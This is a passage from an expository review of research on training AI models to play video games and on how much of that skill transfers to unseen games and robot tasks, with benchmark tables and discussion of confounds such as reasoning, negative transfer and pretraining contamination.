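Most moments in a recording contribute little to success, so they gave more weight to the useful ones. The weight of the action at step $t$ is

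$$w_t \propto \rho_t \cdot \max(1, c_t),$$

where $c_t$ is larger for the last few actions before a rise in progress, and $\rho_t$ reduces the weight of useless repetition and of actions that lead to failure. With invented numbers, a jump that gets the player over a gap might have $c = 4$ and $\rho = 1$, while walking into a wall again might have $c = 0$ and $\rho = 0.25$. The model would then see the jump 16 times as often in training.

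The researchers held out 50 of the 568 games as a test called PlayerBench. They also tested on *GameWorld* (2026), another group's benchmark of 170 tasks in 34 browser games, none of which were in the training collection. The table shows average progress on the tasks as a percentage, where 100 means completing every task.

| Player | PlayerBench | GameWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 14.3 | 30.0 |
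| Game2Player-9B, the same model after training | 31.2 | 53.1 |
| GameScaling-9B | 9.6 | 23.6 |
| Player-1, 9 billion weights | 19.0 | 34.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.9 | 65.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| People | 69.4 | 82.6 |

GameScaling-9B scored below the untrained Qwen3.5-9B on both tests. The unfamiliar browser games may have lowered its scores, but it also used different software to connect to them, so the result isn't clear evidence of negative transfer. Player-1's GameWorld score comes from a test that allowed 400 steps instead of 100. The people who played PlayerBench were new to the games, while an expert set the human score on GameWorld.

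Game2Player gained 23 points on GameWorld, but most of that gain appears only when the model can write out its reasoning before it acts, which Jiang and colleagues call thinking. The gain may therefore be weaker evidence of transfer than its size suggests.

| Test | Thinking | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayerBench | Off | 16.2 | 28.6 |
| PlayerBench | On | 14.3 | 31.2 |
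| GameWorld | Off | 28.7 | 33.9 |
| GameWorld | On | 30.0 | 53.1 |

On GameWorld, training alone added 5.2 points and thinking alone added 1.3, but together they added 24.4. The recordings included some notes and reasoning from the model that played from screenshots, so Game2Player may have learned useful habits for planning its moves. It may also have learned to turn plans it could already make into key presses that work. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

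The evidence about control is more direct. In *Give Up*, a platform game from PlayerBench, how far the character jumps depends largely on how long the player holds a key. A version of Game2Player with 4 billion weights chose how long to hold the key on 47% of its presses, up from 1% before training. Its progress in the game rose from 12.3% to 92.5%. In a bowling game, it learned to wait and follow the ball, and destroyed 39 bricks instead of two.

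The 9-billion-weight model scored 38.0 on GameWorld without thinking when trained only on the programs' recordings, more than when trained on both kinds of recording. Jiang and colleagues suggest that precise timing carried over from the programs. But the difference is only 4.1 points, and scores from repeated tests of the same trained model had a standard deviation of up to 2.5 points.

The test gave the model a guide to the controls, so it did not have to discover what each key did. It also played with the game paused. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) uses more demanding training, in which a small model practises in 395 browser games with only a general instruction to find out the controls and make progress, so it also learns to work out the controls.

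During Game2Player's training, progress on PlayerBench rose until the end, but progress on GameWorld levelled off after about a third of the way. PlayerBench comes from the same collection as the training games, so it is probably more closely related to them than GameWorld is. The pattern resembles the two phases that GameScaling reported from a separate experiment with a different kind of data.

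### Which skills transfer from generated games

If broad training teaches separate skills, removing the games that teach one skill should reduce performance only on the test games that need it. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* tested this with Script2Play, a policy that learned from scripted experts in automatically generated games. The full version trained on 123.4 hours of play in 41 games made with Roblox, plus 26.9 hours of Minecraft.

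A coding agent created the games to target particular skills. Some tasks came in pairs with the same scene but different instructions, such as shooting all the red targets or all the blue ones. A policy that ignores the instruction can't succeed at both. The software also varied the characters, scenery and camera so the policy wouldn't depend on one visual style.

The researchers then tested Script2Play on five three-dimensional games from OmniGameArena, which uses a different game engine, the software that handles a game's graphics and physics. Script2Play averaged 0.640 out of 1, compared with 0.361 for GameScaling-9B and 0.064 for NitroGen. NitroGen was at a disadvantage because the games require following instructions. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.473, but is well behind the leading models of late 2026.

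The researchers trained seven smaller versions from the same pretrained model, using different combinations of Roblox games, to find out what each kind of practice contributed. They tested each version on a shooting game, an obstacle course and a dodging game.

| Training games | Shooting | Obstacle course | Dodging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 0.722 | 0.066 | 0.108 |
| Obstacle courses | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.139 |
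| Dodging | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.744 |
| Combat and obstacle courses | 0.985 | 0.370 | 0.118 |
| Combat and dodging | 0.991 | 0.014 | 0.812 |
| Obstacle courses and dodging | 0.000 | 0.233 | 0.427 |
| All three | 0.969 | 0.288 | 0.428 |
| None (random play) | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.088 |

Every version trained on combat did well in the new shooting game, and the rest scored zero. The pattern was much the same in the other two games. Script2Play could therefore use a skill in a game with new graphics and physics, but it rarely learned one skill by practising another. All seven versions used the same keys and mouse, so familiarity with the interface wasn't enough to do well.

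The table also shows negative transfer. Adding obstacle courses to dodging practice lowered the dodging score from 0.744 to 0.427, because the policy had learned to run forward on the courses and kept doing so when it should have stayed in place, which made it fall. Having less dodging practice doesn't explain the drop on its own, since adding combat games reduced the share of dodging by the same amount and the score didn't fall.

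Script2Play also did fairly well in ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, without training on it. It averaged 12.92 points on four maps, against 14.54 for the much larger Game-TARS model. It scored 22.94 on a map where it had to defend a line, but only 4.08 on one of the two maps where it had to search for enemies and supplies. It receives only the current image, so it has no record of where it has already looked.

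### From Minecraft to other worlds and robots

A version of Script2Play trained only on Minecraft did not transfer in this way. It succeeded at 45.9% of Minecraft tasks, compared with 31.5% for OpenHA, a policy that learned from human play. But in the same five OmniGameArena games, the two averaged 0.028 and 0.023, respectively. Better training data improved play in Minecraft but made almost no difference in the other games, consistent with Kaneko's result. The Minecraft-only version also started from an older pretrained model than the full version, so adding the Roblox games accounts for only part of the gap between its score of 0.028 and the full version's 0.640.

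Cai, Mu and colleagues had more success with a narrower skill in *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (2025). Their agent receives an image of a scene from another viewpoint with a target object marked, and has to find that object in its own view, approach it and interact with it. After reinforcement learning on automatically generated Minecraft tasks, the agent could do this in other three-dimensional worlds and on a real robot without further training.

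These results are compatible because the two tests required different skills. Matching two views of an object and moving towards it work the same way in any three-dimensional space, and the marked image shows the agent what to do. OmniGameArena also requires timed jumps and aiming, which an agent may learn badly or not at all from Minecraft. The skills that carried over in the 2025 study were therefore spatial vision and steering, and knowledge of Minecraft's rules would not have helped the robot.

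Training on games can help a model with robot tasks even when the controls have nothing in common. In *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining* (2026), a model learned to predict game players' inputs and the next frames of video before training on robot tasks. It succeeded 90.55% of the time on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 85.90% for a model trained without the games, a reduction in failures of about a third.

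Both models had the same robot demonstrations and the same amount of robot training, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. But the first model also had an extra stage of training, and spending that stage predicting ordinary videos might have helped as much. A game's key presses don't control a robot arm, so the first model probably carried over an ability to see how objects move and what follows from an action.

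### Small games as the training ground

Luo and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Yi and colleagues used distillation, training a model with 4 billion weights to imitate hand-written programs that played two or three browser games. The model then played two new ones, GeoDash and Doodle Jump.

On the first task, the student succeeded in 26 of 30 runs in one game and 24 of 30 in the other, while the best results from other methods were 19 and 12. No method succeeded in any run of the second task, but it required the player to get further than was possible in the 100 steps the test allowed, so these failures are little evidence about transfer. Partial progress is more informative. The student got 58.0% of the way in GeoDash, about the same as the best alternative at 59.6%, and 39.4% of the way in Doodle Jump, compared with 24.3% for the best alternative.

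The student may have learned when to press a key as an obstacle approaches, which is useful in many such games. But its advantage disappeared on the longer GeoDash task, so what it learned didn't always help it survive longer.

Training on a wider variety of small games also helps, but the effect can be slight. *Game-RL* (2025) describes training a model with 3 billion weights on about 5,000 examples from 4, 10 or 20 games. The model trained on 20 games improved most on unseen games, by 1.8%. Because the total number of examples stayed the same, this is good evidence that variety mattered, although a gain that small would be easy to miss in actual play.

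Transfer can also be limited to games that closely resemble the training game. In *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026), a small model trained on all of the games, which it played through dialogue, and then received extra training aimed at its mistakes. The benefits of the extra training spread mainly to variants of Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word. These variants share a rule about what each guess reveals, so the model may have learned to apply that rule more reliably.

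*Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, a 2025 paper by Wang, Wu and Xu, describes an agent that starts each game knowing only which actions are available. After every attempt, a language model reviews what happened, revises a written list of the game's rules and updates its advice on strategy. The agent learned Minesweeper, Frozen Lake and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) this way.

The rules that the agent writes for Minesweeper are useless in Sokoban, but it reuses the procedure of playing, comparing the result with its current rules, correcting them and trying again. However, the language model has almost certainly read about all three games, so after a few moves it may have recognised Minesweeper instead of discovering how it works.

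None of these small-game studies tested its program in StarCraft or Minecraft. The nearest case for Minecraft is Player-1, which improved at Minecraft combat after practising in 16 small games, but it had already been trained to imitate recordings of Minecraft. For StarCraft, the nearest case is the "thought game", which Liu and colleagues built to resemble it. A clean test would use small games that weren't designed around the target game and a model that hadn't trained on it.

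### Do the models already know the test games?

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that more experience in one fixed world can't replace practice in worlds with different rules and controls. *IPR-1* (2026) supports this with a model pretrained on more than 1,000 games. The model improved as the number of training games grew, and it could play unseen games without further training.

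One objection to these tests is that a game left out of a model's gameplay training can still appear in its pretraining data, which includes guides, forum posts and sometimes the source code of popular games. SIMA 2 had not trained on Minecraft, but Gemini's pretraining data surely included text about it. The Gemini 4 Argon agents that killed the Ender Dragon relied heavily on knowledge from pretraining.

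Comparing the same model before and after training partly answers the objection. Qwen3.5-9B had already been trained on the same texts before it became Game2Player-9B, so prior knowledge alone can't explain why its score rose. All the small versions of Script2Play also began with the same knowledge, yet those without combat practice scored zero in the shooting game.

But training may have taught the model to use what it had already learned. In the tower-defence game Kingdom Rush, Qwen3.5-4B clicked and pressed keys for 100 steps without building a tower. After training on other games, it opened the building menu beside the road, waited until it had enough gold and built all four towers it needed by step 56. Kingdom Rush is popular, so the model may have already learned that towers belong beside the road and needed only the skill to act on it. The large effect of thinking on GameWorld also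 fits this explanation.

Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing obscure games. *GameBoyWorlds* includes fan-made versions of Game Boy games, which are less likely to be in language models' training data. For each of five game series, it also pairs a training game with a test game. An agent may explore the training game with no time limit, rewards or instructions before it attempts tasks in the test game.

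Another option is to generate new games, though these may closely resemble existing ones. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) used two language models to invent 1,000 games each, then filtered out the unsuitable ones. Only ten of GPT-4o's games passed the filter, and eight of those were nearly identical to noughts and crosses. The stronger model, o1, produced 126 games that passed, with much more varied rules.

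The exposure study by Onoda and colleagues avoids most of the objection, because their network learned only from recordings of games, not from text. Before practising in a new game, it predicted no more than 3% of frames exactly, however many games it had trained on. Training on more games helped only after practice, when it reduced the number of errors, so broad training made new rules easier to learn but did not teach them in advance.

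General-purpose models currently play unseen games better than the small models trained on hundreds of games. GPT-6.1 Sol made twice as much progress as Game2Player-9B on PlayerBench, and its successors have solved ARC-AGI-3, whose test games are private. This suggests that skill in unfamiliar games can come largely from training on other things. However, the general-purpose models are also much larger, so gameplay training might still improve them. The clearest contribution of gameplay training so far is teaching smaller models to see what is happening in a game and to time and carry out their actions.
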